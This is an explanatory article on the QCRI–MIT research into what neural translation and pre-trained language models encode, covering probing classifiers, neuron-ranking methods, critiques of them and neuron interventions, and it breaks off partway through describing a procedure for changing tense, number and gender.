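# Nadir Durrani and the QCRI–MIT collaboration on interpreting language models

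## The two groups and their first studies of translation models

Between 2017 and 2020, computer scientists in Doha and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a series of papers on what neural networks learn about language when they are trained to translate it. Nadir Durrani, Hassan Sajjad and Fahim Dalvi worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University. James Glass, Yonatan Belinkov and Anthony Bau worked at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Their research belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. The field exists because training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of numbers inside such a network.

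### The agreement and the people

In October 2012, before this research began, QCRI and CSAIL signed an agreement for a seven-year programme. According to a press release carried by Zawya (2012), scientists from both sides would lead each project together, and both institutions would hold rights to any invention. MIT News (2012) listed the planned fields as distributed systems, data analytics, social computing and Arabic language technologies. The programme continued past its first term, and its website, QCRI-CSAIL, reported a joint meeting in October 2019, in the eighth year. The site's project lists for 2017 contain one entry on language, about Arabic speech and text, and none on interpretability. But in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, the long journal article that brings together the early work, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge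 QCRI's funding as part of the collaboration with CSAIL.

Durrani's home page lists a post at the University of Edinburgh under Philipp Koehn, where he worked on statistical machine translation. Statistical systems used separate components to choose words, order them, and keep the output fluent. Durrani had built some of these components, including a model of word order and, with Sajjad, a method for spelling out unknown words in another script. The two had published together since 2010. Neural machine translation then replaced the separate components with one network, made up of an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The journal article opens by contrasting the two designs, and people who had built the old components would naturally wonder which parts of the network now did those jobs.

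At MIT, Glass was a senior research scientist and Belinkov his doctoral student. Belinkov finished his doctorate in May 2018 with a thesis on the same theme, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, and by 2019 also held a post at Harvard. Bau was an MIT undergraduate. He is not David Bau, who is known for "Network Dissection", a 2017 method for labelling the units of image-recognition networks.

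### Who led which papers

The table lists the main joint papers on interpretability. All the venues are conferences except *Computational Linguistics*, a journal. In these papers, a "neuron" is a single number in the list of numbers that a network computes for a word.

| Year | Venue | First author | Question | Glass a co-author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACL | Belinkov (MIT) | Which parts of a translation model capture word structure? | Yes |
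| 2017 | IJCNLP | Belinkov (MIT) | Do higher layers capture more meaning? | Yes |
| 2017 | IJCNLP | Dalvi (QCRI) | How much grammar does the decoder learn, and does adding more help? | No |
| 2019 | AAAI | Dalvi (QCRI) | Which neurons matter for a given property? | Yes |
| 2019 | AAAI | Dalvi (QCRI) | Software for analysing neurons (NeuroX) | Yes |
| 2019 | ICLR | Bau (MIT) | Which neurons recur across separately trained models, and can one steer a translation with them? | Yes |
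| 2019 | NAACL | Durrani (QCRI) | Do words, word pieces or letters make the best input? | No |
| 2020 | *Computational Linguistics* | Belinkov (MIT) and Durrani (QCRI), equally | What do translation models capture of word structure, syntax and meaning? | Yes |
| 2020 | EMNLP | Durrani (QCRI) | Where do general-purpose language models keep grammatical knowledge? | No |

QCRI authors led the work that ranks neurons by a classifier's weights, MIT authors led the work that compares neurons across models, and both groups led papers that test whole layers. Author order is only indirect evidence of who had which idea, because practice varies between groups. The author lists do show that QCRI did more than assist an MIT project, since QCRI authors are listed first, alone or jointly, on six of the nine papers, and Glass is absent from three.

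The authors gave practical reasons for the research. In the journal article, Belinkov and colleagues complain that developers of neural translation systems work largely by trial and error. Knowing what each part of a network captures could guide design choices, such as whether a system for Czech should read words or letters. They note that people dispute whether interpretability is necessary at all, and they do not try to settle the question.

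### How a probing classifier works

The early papers share one method, the probing classifier or probe. It has three steps.

1. Train a translation model in the usual way on pairs of sentences. Nobody gives it any grammatical labels.
2. Freeze the model, so that its numbers no longer change, and run new sentences through it. For every word, record the representation: the list of numbers, typically 500, that a chosen layer computes for that word in that sentence.
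3. Train a small separate classifier that takes one such list and predicts a label for the word, such as "plural noun". Then measure its accuracy on sentences held back from its training.

If w is a word in sentence s and ENC(w, s) is its representation, the early probes computed

label probabilities = softmax(W · ReLU(V · ENC(w, s))),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Step three adjusts only the tables of weights V and W. The classifier never sees the neighbouring words. Whatever it finds out about context must already lie in the representation, because the translation model put it there.

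The researchers reasoned that if a simple classifier could accurately predict a word's part of speech from its representation, the representation contained that information. They kept the classifier weak because a powerful one might learn the task itself. For the journal article they weakened it further, to a linear classifier that only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. They mostly compared one representation with another, which requires less of the method than an absolute claim about what a model "knows".

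### Word structure

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks in Arabic, German, French, Czech and Hebrew. Morphology is the internal structure of words, such as endings for number and tense. The systems were LSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence word by word and retain information from earlier words.

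Their clearest result was that the probe identified parts of speech and morphology more accurately when the translation system built its word vectors from letters. A word-based system gives each word in its vocabulary its own vector, so "book" and "books" start out as unrelated as "book" and "river". A character-based system builds the vector from the word's letters. With an Arabic–English system and hand-checked Arabic labels, the probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 80.31% with word-based input and 93.66% with character-based input. Translation also improved, from 24.7 to 28.4 BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation). On full morphological labels, of which Arabic has 1,969 in this scheme, accuracy rose from 67.66% to 81.66%, compared with 84.1% for a dedicated Arabic tagger.

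Most of the advantage came from rare words. In an Arabic–Hebrew system, using letters raised part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from the training data. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix and marks many plurals with a suffix, and a network given letters can learn both patterns and apply them to new words. For French, accuracy rose by less than a point, from 94.61% to 95.55%.

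More surprisingly, representations from the first layer of a two-layer encoder predicted word structure better than those from the second in every language tested. Yet adding the second layer improved the translations, by 1.11 BLEU for the word-based Arabic–Hebrew system. The authors guessed that the first layer deals with the form of words and the second with their meaning, though none of their labels at that stage measured meaning.

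They also varied the target language, training systems to translate the same Arabic sentences into English, German and Hebrew. English gave the best Arabic representations, then German, then Hebrew, although Hebrew might be expected to make the encoder capture the most Arabic word structure because the two languages have similar grammar. One explanation is that translating into English is easier and so yields a better model overall. To test this, they trained an autoencoder, a network that merely reproduces its Arabic input. It scored very high on BLEU, but its representations were worse for predicting grammar than those of the translation models. Good representations therefore depend on training the network to translate, not just on a high score.

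The autoencoder result held up in later experiments, but the ranking of target languages held up less well. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, one of the two IJCNLP papers, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) trained English systems on two million sentences of United Nations text and found differences of about half a point between most target languages. When they cut the data to 200,000 sentences, the spread widened again to between 1 and 2.5 points. Much of the original effect therefore seems to depend on small training sets.

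Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, disputed the finding itself. They trained systems from French into Italian, German and English and probed for tense, number and gender separately, where the QCRI–MIT group had used one combined label. The target language made a significant difference only for gender. The probe did best on gender when the target was Italian, whose genders often match the French ones, and worst when it was English, the easiest target by BLEU. They then removed gender marking from the Italian training text. Translation scores rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2, while the probe's accuracy on French gender fell sharply. This is the stronger experiment because it changes the suspected cause while keeping the language pair fixed. It suggests that an encoder learns a grammatical feature to the extent that it can carry the feature over into the translation. The journal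 article acknowledges the contrary result and calls for more study.

The same critics showed that a probe can score well by memorising each word's label. They gave a meaningless yes-or-no label to a random half of the French vocabulary and trained a probe to predict it from word vectors that contain no context. A linear probe reached 86% and a non-linear one 98%, because both had memorised the labels of words that appeared in both training and testing. Bisazza and Tump avoided the problem by using different words for training and testing.

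The United Nations study allows a rough check of how far this affects the QCRI–MIT figures, because it includes a baseline that looks up each word's most frequent label and ignores the network. For English parts of speech, the baseline scored 91.95% and the best layers scored about 92%, so the network's representations did about as well as the lookup. The United Nations study notes that the earlier ACL comparison used a much weaker baseline. In the journal article, representations from character-based models beat the stricter baseline, scoring 95.8% against 90.1% for English parts of speech and 85.2% against 70.4% for Czech morphology.

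### The decoder result and its correction

The ACL study originally concluded that decoders learn little morphology, because the decoder of an English–Arabic system scored 43.93% on Arabic parts of speech while the encoder of an Arabic–English system scored 89.62%. A revised version, posted online with a note that the section has updated results, puts the decoder at 86.71%. This reverses the conclusion, since the encoder and decoder are nearly level.

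The correction also overturned the claim about attention, the mechanism that lets the decoder draw on a weighted average of the encoder's outputs for each new word. Originally, the decoder's representations improved when the authors removed attention, which suggested that attention made it less necessary for the decoder to learn grammar. In the corrected figures, removing attention lowers the decoder's score by about one point and the encoder's from 89.62% to 74.10%. The note includes no reason for the revision.

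This matters for the other IJCNLP paper, which took the decoder's poor performance as its starting point. In *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017) reported 44.55% for German morphology in the decoder against 89.5% in the encoder, with a similar gap for Czech. They attributed the gap to the help the decoder gets from the encoder and from attention. This explanation is best set aside, because the numbers look much like the ones the group later withdrew and are hard to reconcile with the journal article, in which decoders sometimes do better than encoders.

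The treatment can stand on its own. Dalvi and colleagues tried three ways of teaching the decoder grammar outright. Appending a string of grammatical labels to each target sentence made translations worse. Showing the network every source sentence twice, once to produce words and once to produce labels, made them better. So did the third method, a second output layer that predicts the label of each word. Training then maximises

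(1 − λ) · log P(translation | source) + λ · log P(labels | source),

summed over all sentences, where λ sets how much the labels count. Translation was best at λ = 0.2. The two successful methods gained up to 0.6 BLEU, most of it from English into German. That is a small improvement, but the authors measured it on translations and not with a probe, so the doubts about the decoder figures do not reach it.

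### Meaning, syntax and the choice of units

The United Nations study tested the guess that higher layers deal with meaning. It used 66 semantic tags, which make distinctions that parts of speech miss. In "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", the pronoun has the same part of speech but a different function, and Spanish needs a different word for each. On these tags the representations scored 87% to 88%, against 82% for the dictionary baseline. The fourth and highest layer was best for four of the five target languages and equalled the first layer for Chinese. This supports the guess, but the margin over the first layer was small, at under one point, though statistically significant. The gain was largest for discourse relations, such as whether an "and" joins two clauses or two nouns.

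The effect is much stronger for relations between words. For the journal article, Belinkov and colleagues gave the probe the representations of two words already known to be grammatically linked and had it predict the type of link, such as subject or object. Accuracy for English was 93.4%, compared with 67.1% for guessing the pair's most frequent link. Higher layers did better in nearly every case, by 20 to 25 points for some loose connections such as subordinate clauses and appositions. The distance between the two words explains much of this difference. As it increased, accuracy fell by as much as 25% in low layers but by less than 5% in high layers.

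Two controls suggest that training to translate produces this pattern. In untrained networks with random weights, representations got worse after the first layer. In an English autoencoder, the top layer reached about 80%, compared with 88% for the translation models in the same experiment.

The article reports inconsistent figures for semantic relations, such as who did something and for whose benefit. The text gives 85% for Czech and 80% for English, while the table gives 87.8% and 81.5%. Both sets of figures are more than 20 points above the baseline, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

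By then most translation systems read pieces of words rather than whole words or letters. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, merges frequent letter sequences and may split "shooting" into "sho" and "oting". Another tool, Morfessor, splits words into meaningful parts, in this case "shoot" and "ing". In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) compared such units and found that letters were better for morphology and more robust to noisy input, while word pieces were slightly better for syntax. The journal article reports the same pattern, with letters up to 14 points ahead of whole words on morphology, and Morfessor's pieces usually ahead of byte-pair ones. Letters may do worse on syntax partly because a network that starts from letters needs more layers. Adding a layer closed the gap with Morfessor for Czech–English, but not for translation out of English.

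The last comparison was between models for one language pair and multilingual models that share a single network among German, Spanish, French and Czech, each paired with English. For Czech into English, the probe's accuracy on morphology rose from 78.9% to 82.1% in a multilingual model of the same size, and to 84.0% in a larger one. Enlarging the single-pair model did not help (77.7%), so size alone cannot explain the gain. The authors attribute it to what the languages have in common, but the multilingual models also trained on four times as many sentence pairs, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. On syntax, however, the larger multilingual model scored 88.7%, lower than the ordinary Czech model's 90.6%.

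All these experiments used LSTM networks, which transformers were already replacing when the article went to press. The authors cite one study that found a similar order of layers in transformer translation models, but they leave open whether the findings hold for transformers in general.

They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, a limit that better baselines would not remove. A probe can show that a property is present in a representation, but not that the model uses it to translate. Nor does a probe's overall accuracy on a layer of 500 numbers show which of them carry the information. To address this, they propose changing something inside the network and seeing whether the translation changes, as Bau's 2019 study had begun to do with single neurons.

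## Ranking neurons by the weights of a classifier

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues proposed linguistic correlation analysis, a method for finding which neurons in a layer carry grammatical information. According to a note on the paper, the three QCRI authors contributed equally. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so a neuron with a large weight has a large effect on its prediction. In MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* (2019), Belinkov compared the neurons to knobs and the weights to a measure of how much each knob matters.

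### From weights to a ranking

The procedure has five steps.

1. As in the earlier studies, record the value of every neuron in a translation model's encoder for every word. The encoders in this study had about 2,000 neurons.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict each word's label, such as "noun", from those values.
3. During that training, add a penalty on the size of the weights, known as the elastic net.
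4. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights, so that a strongly negative weight counts as much as a strongly positive one.
5. Merge the separate lists for nouns, verbs and so on into one ranking.

Training with the penalty minimises

−Σ log P(label | word) + λ₁ · Σ|θ| + λ₂ · Σθ²,

where θ stands for the weights. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probability. The λ₁ term, called L1, drives the less useful weights all the way to zero and leaves a few neurons standing. Used alone, it has a drawback: if several neurons carry much the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. The λ₂ term, called L2, corrects for this. One weight of 1 costs as much under L1 as two weights of 0.5, but under L2 it costs twice as much, so L2 favours sharing the weight among similar neurons. The authors chose the two λ values by hand,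 settling on 0.00001 for both, which cost the probe about half a point of accuracy. Raising λ₁ to 0.01 roughly halved the accuracy.

To illustrate the merging step, suppose there are four neurons and two labels, and the weights for each label add up to 1.

| Neuron | Noun weight | Verb weight | Joins the ranking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90% |
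| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 50% |

The algorithm first selects just enough top neurons to cover 50% of each label's total weight. Neuron 1 is enough for nouns and neuron 4 for verbs, so these two rank first. At 90%, nouns need neurons 1 and 2 (0.6 + 0.3) and verbs need neurons 4 and 3 (0.7 + 0.2), so neurons 2 and 3 are added. Such large steps leave ties, so the real algorithm raises the percentage in small ones. With steps of ten points, neuron 2 would be added at 70% and neuron 3 at 80%. Because the percentages apply to each label separately, every label's highest-weighted neurons appear near the top of the ranking.

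### Testing the ranking

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set most of the neurons to zero and measured how well the probe still predicted parts of speech. They then trained a new probe on only the neurons they had kept. The accuracies below are for English words in an English–French translation model.

| Neurons kept | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
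| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The gap with the original probe is large but unsurprising, since that probe had learned to rely on the top neurons and almost ignore the bottom ones. The retrained figures are more informative. A new probe reached 80.6% using only the neurons ranked last, so the information is spread far beyond the top of the list, although the top neurons still carry more of it.

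As before, looking up each word's most frequent label is a strong baseline. It scores 91.6% on the same English test, only about two points below the full set of neurons. On French morphology, the translation model's neurons did worse than the lookup, at 88.0% against 89.5%, which the authors do not mention. The neurons did clearly better than the lookup on semantic tags, at 90.1% against 84.2%.

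Belinkov told MIT News that the ablation results proved the neurons to be "important to the classification process". That is accurate, but the probe does the classification, not the translation model. In the AAAI paper, the researchers also zeroed neurons in the translation model itself. Zeroing them in the order of the part-of-speech or semantic ranking made translations worse, but less so than following a ranking from the paper's other method, which compares separately trained models and needs no labels.

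### Focused and distributed properties

The weights also give an estimate of how many neurons a property occupies. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that together hold 25% of the total weight. Months took only a couple of neurons, and question adverbs such as "when" took fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen each, and locations were similarly spread out. This makes sense because there are only twelve months but no fixed list of nouns or places.

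Some of the focused neurons are easy to recognise. The five words that most strongly activated neuron 1925 in the English–French model were August, July, January, September and October, and the sixth was "presidential". Another neuron responded to "no", "not" and "nothing". A single neuron can also separate two labels. Neuron 1902, for example, had high positive values on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and high negative values on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated".

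The counts depend on the penalty, because a larger λ₁ concentrates the weight in fewer neurons. The conclusion that months need fewer neurons than nouns is therefore safer than any particular count.

### The NeuroX toolkit

*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) made these analyses available through a graphical interface. A user loads a trained model and some text, chooses a ranking method and gets a list of neurons. Selecting a neuron highlights the words in the text that activate it and lists the words that activate it most. The user can then set the neuron to zero or another value and see how the translation and its overall score change. The paper suggests using this to counter gender bias, by finding the neurons responsible for gender and changing their values to get the desired form.

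The first version of NeuroX worked with only one translation library. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes its redesign as a Python library that supports any transformer model in the widely used Hugging Face format. Users who have no labelled data can write a rule instead, such as one that marks every word ending in "-ing".

Later tools have mostly taken a different approach. *ConceptTracer*, a 2026 paper on a tool for analysing neurons, names Neuronpedia as the only current application for exploring representations interactively, which overlooks NeuroX. The paper also notes that Neuronpedia centres on features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that separate information mixed together across many neurons.

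### Neurons in general-purpose language models

By 2020, researchers had shifted their attention from translation models to language models that learn from large amounts of text and are then used for many tasks. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to four of them in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. ELMo is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer counterpart. BERT, also a transformer, learned by filling in hidden words, and XLNet learned by predicting words in varying orders. All four are tiny by today's standards; the version of BERT they used has 110 million parameters.

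Choosing the penalties by hand had been slow and error-prone, so Durrani and colleagues automated it. For each pair of λ values, they computed

0.5 · (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 · (A_none − A_current).

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom 20% of neurons. A_none is its accuracy without any penalty, and A_current is its accuracy with the penalties under test. The search looks for a ranking that separates useful from useless neurons with little loss of accuracy. Because the search selects for a wide gap between top and bottom neurons, finding one is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

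They then looked for the smallest useful set of neurons. Starting from the top of the ranking, they added 1% of the neurons at a time and retrained the probe until it was within half a point of the accuracy of a probe using the whole network. The hardest task was CCG supertagging, which gives each word a detailed label for its role in the sentence's syntax.

| | ELMo | T-ELMo | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
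| Neurons in the model | 3,072 | 7,168 | 9,984 | 9,984 |
| Needed for parts of speech | 368 | 430 | 400 | 400 |
| Needed for semantic tags | 307 | 716 | 400 | 400 |
| Needed for CCG supertags | 1,014 | 2,365 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

About 4% of BERT's neurons were enough to tag parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all of them, while syntax required 15%. The choice of neurons also mattered much less for syntax. With only 20% of BERT's neurons kept and no retraining of the probe, part-of-speech accuracy was 90.2% for the top neurons and 28.5% for a random selection, while accuracy on CCG supertags was 75.1% and 71.1%, respectively.

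Durrani and colleagues checked whether their probes were memorising words, the problem that Bisazza and Tump had demonstrated with random labels. They measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy when every word has a randomly assigned label. A probe that memorises words does well on both and so has low selectivity. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity was 14.5 points with all the neurons and 31.7 with the selected 400. They take the increase as support for their selection, but some increase was likely anyway because a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights for memorising words than one with 9,984.

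The models also differed in where they stored the information. In general, the neurons for parts of speech and word meaning were in the lower layers and those for syntax were in the higher ones, as in the earlier results on translation models. In BERT, however, the neurons were spread across all the layers. In XLNet, fewer neurons served several labels at once than in the other models. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) later extended the analysis in a journal article, *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, which reports that further training on a specific task moves linguistic information from higher to lower layers.

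One reason so few neurons can be enough is that many of the others are near-duplicates. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped neurons whose values rose and fell together and kept one neuron, picked at random, from each group. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons or 92% of XLNet's this way without any loss of accuracy in classifiers for a range of tasks. When they instead used linguistic correlation analysis to pick neurons for each task separately, they could discard at least 92% and keep 97% of the performance. Ten of BERT's neurons were enough for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

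"Discard" means leaving the neurons out of the classifier's input. BERT still had to compute many of them, so the figures do not mean that one could delete 85% of the network. Redundancy also makes any ranking harder to interpret. If two neurons carry the same information, one may rank near the top and the other near the bottom, which would help explain why the lowest-ranked neurons did so well after retraining.

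### Antverg and Belinkov's criticism

The most searching criticism came from one of the collaborators, Belinkov, who had moved to the Technion in Israel and worked there with Omer Antverg. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) objected that researchers were testing a ranking with the same probe that had produced it, which confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. They also objected that researchers were measuring what information the neurons encode, even though the model might not use that information.

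To separate probes from rankings, Antverg and Belinkov swapped them around. They worked with multilingual BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer, and tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, covering nine languages and attributes such as gender, number and tense. One ranking came from a slightly modified linguistic correlation analysis. A second came from a probe that assumes the neurons' values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and adds the most helpful neuron one at a time. Their own ranking, Probeless, uses no classifier:

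r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|.

Here q(z) is the average representation of words with value z, such as "singular", and the sum runs over pairs of values. If a neuron averages 0.8 on singular words and 0.1 on plural ones, it scores 0.7. The neurons with the highest scores come first. The researchers also tried each ranking in reverse and a random ranking.

In almost half the combinations, the rankings beat random order and random order beat the reversed rankings, as hoped. In the rest, one of the two probes did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its highest-ranked neurons. A high score could therefore reflect the probe more than the neurons. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate but had lower selectivity, which suggests that it was memorising words. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it could use only a few neurons.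 Still, for any given probe, each ranking usually did better than its reverse, so the rankings are informative.

For the second objection, they changed neurons inside multilingual BERT and looked at which word it then predicted. A change counted as successful if it altered only the attribute in question. When they intervened on tense, for example, turning "makes" into "made" was a success, but turning it into "prepared" was not.

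Setting neurons to zero worked badly. In most cases, they could zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons without affecting the output, and the errors that eventually appeared were mostly common words or punctuation. Moving the neurons towards the values typical of another label worked far better:

new value = old value + α · (q(z′) − q(z)),

with α falling from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. On Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same 50 never did.

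*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) helps to explain the difference. Between 63% and 72% of the neurons it selected for a language had a negative average on that language. Zero was within their normal range, so zeroing them did no detectable damage, whereas setting them to their average on other languages did. A neuron can therefore matter even if zeroing it has no detectable effect.

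Probeless usually produced more successful changes than the other two rankings, and with fewer neurons. On Spanish number in the last layer, it reached 40% with 80 neurons, compared with 23% with 150 for the linear ranking and 16% with 140 for the Gaussian one. The linear ranking did better on English tense in the last layer, reaching 51% against 46% for Probeless, but it needed twice as many neurons. The Gaussian ranking had been the best for small sets of neurons in the probing tests but was generally the worst here, which is good evidence that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses.

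However, the comparison is unfair to the linear ranking. Probeless picks the neurons whose averages differ most between labels, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so the neurons that Probeless picks are moved furthest. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar fault in the earlier tests, where the method of evaluation favoured the ranking it resembled.

### Letting the methods vote

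In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad accept the first objection and add evidence for it. They trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons, and it identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 96% for the top 100 neurons from Probeless. Because random neurons do almost as well, the classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of a ranking's quality.

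There is no list of the correct neurons for nouns, so Fan and colleagues proposed judging each method by how much the other methods agree with it. Their first measure, AvgOverlap, takes the top neurons from two methods, divides the number they share by the number that appear in either list, and averages the result over all the other methods. The second, NeuronVote, gives more credit for neurons that the other methods rank near the top. They compared six methods on BERT and two related models.

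Probeless came first on both measures. On BERT, its NeuronVote score for parts of speech was 0.532, compared with 0.514 for linguistic correlation analysis, 0.169 for the Gaussian method and 0.021 for random selection. The score for linguistic correlation analysis fell from 0.544 in the middle of BERT to 0.391 in the last layer, while the score for Probeless barely changed. The researchers suspect that neurons in the last layers are highly correlated with one another, which makes it harder to identify individual ones.

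According to the abstract, ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for the closest pairs, such as Probeless and linguistic correlation analysis at 66%. Even Probeless had an average overlap of only 0.269 with the other methods.

Voting deals with part of the first objection, because it doesn't rely on a probe to evaluate its own ranking. It also has weaknesses, some of which Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Similar methods can form a "lobby", and a method that finds good neurons the others miss will score poorly. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, though the one with only an L2 penalty often disagreed with the other two. Neurons can also be redundant, so two methods that pick different neurons carrying the same information will appear to disagree.

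The second objection remains unanswered because all six methods measure an association between a neuron's values and a label, so they could all give a high rank to a neuron that the model never uses. NeuroX now includes Probeless and the voting measures, but comparing rankings can't replace changing the model and observing its output.

The same problem persists in research on current models. *CRANE* (2026) objects that studies of language-specific neurons often treat selective activation as proof of importance. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scores the same neurons in two ways, by how much damping a neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer and by how much its value reveals about the label. The two scores can disagree because only the first involves intervening in the model.

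## Matching neurons across models and changing translations

To rank neurons by a probe's weights, researchers must choose a property and label words for it, so they find only what they thought to look for. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked neurons without labels. They reasoned that neurons that behave alike in separately trained models probably matter for translation, since an accident of one training run is unlikely to recur in another. They then changed neurons inside the translation model and looked at its output.

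### Four ways to look for a match

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three for each language, and the other three were autoencoders that reproduced their English input. Within each group of three, every model learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences. All 18 had the same design, a two-layer LSTM that builds words from letters. The researchers ranked only the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer.

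Their main ranking, MaxCorr, compares how neurons respond to the same text. The score of neuron i in model m is

MaxCorr(i, m) = max |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|,

where xᵢ is the list of neuron i's values on every word, j runs over all the neurons in all the other models, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The formula ignores the sign because one model may mark the present tense with high values and another with low ones.

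MinCorr is stricter. It finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and scores the neuron by the weakest of these correlations. Suppose neuron A's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and neuron B's have 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. MaxCorr ranks A first (0.9 against 0.6), while MinCorr ranks B first (0.5 against 0.3).

The remaining two methods account for information that is held in a single neuron in one model but spread over many in another. LinReg predicts a neuron's value from a weighted sum of all the neurons in another model and ranks neurons by how small the error is. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. It reduces each model's values to the main directions in which they vary, then finds the directions that correlate best between two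 models.

### Erasing the matched neurons

To test whether matched neurons matter, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder, set some of its neurons to zero, and had the decoder translate from the rest. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by 2 to 3. MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg gave similar results. Removing the top five SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, but this result is only roughly comparable because removing a direction alters many neurons at once.

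Dalvi and colleagues ran a separate version of the experiment for their AAAI paper, which introduced linguistic correlation analysis. They compared only models for the same language pair, three at a time. The models had identical settings but different training data and different random starting weights.

| | ICLR paper (Bau) | AAAI paper (Dalvi) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked | 500 | About 2,000 |
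| Share that 50 neurons represent | 10% | 2.5% |
| BLEU points lost, top 50 erased | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| BLEU points lost, bottom 50 erased | 2–3 | 0.5 |

In the AAAI paper, Dalvi and colleagues tested whether the method simply picks out the neurons whose values vary most, since erasing those would do damage whether or not other models had similar neurons. They used one model alone to rank neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and erasing neurons in their order did less damage, so comparing models adds information that a single model's statistics don't supply.

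### What the top neurons encode

Many of the top neurons in the English–Spanish model had little to do with grammar. A word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variation in neuron 464 and 88% in neuron 342. Neuron 260 responded to words such as "and" and "or", and word identity explained 94% of its variation. Eight of MinCorr's top ten neurons tracked position, whereas LinReg and SVCCA mostly picked out particular words. Bau and colleagues suggest that a few neurons can represent position because it is simple, while a word's identity involves several kinds of information and so needs more neurons.

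When a translation model had a neuron that clearly detected parentheses, MaxCorr ranked it highly without using parenthesis labels. The researchers tested this by searching each of 15 models for the neuron that best detected words inside brackets or quotation marks. They scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of such words a neuron catches with the share of its detections that are correct. In 13 models, the best neuron scored between 0.54 and 0.76, and MaxCorr ranked it among the top 37 of 500. In the other two, the best neuron scored under 0.4 and ranked below 100th.

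The results for tense were less clear. One neuron in an English–Arabic model had positive values on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative values on past-tense ones such as "published". It also responded to "held" as past tense, although the word has no "-ed" ending, but it responded weakly to nouns like "videos", presumably because of the final "s". The closest match in a French model had a correlation of −0.69 with this neuron, and the closest in a Chinese model −0.51, perhaps because Chinese verbs don't mark tense. In the autoencoders, no correlation was stronger than 0.33 in absolute value. Autoencoders copy English, which doesn't require them to work out tense, and the weak correlations fit the group's earlier finding that they learn poorer grammatical representations.

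The best argument for working without labels is that it can uncover patterns hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for. One neuron, for example, responded strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere. It seems to detect numbered list items, which are common in UN resolutions.

### Changing tense, number and gender

For the control experiment, Bau and colleagues went back to labels. The procedure was as follows.

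1. Use software to label words for tense, number and gender in English sentences and their Spanish translations, and to pair each English word with its Spanish counterpart.
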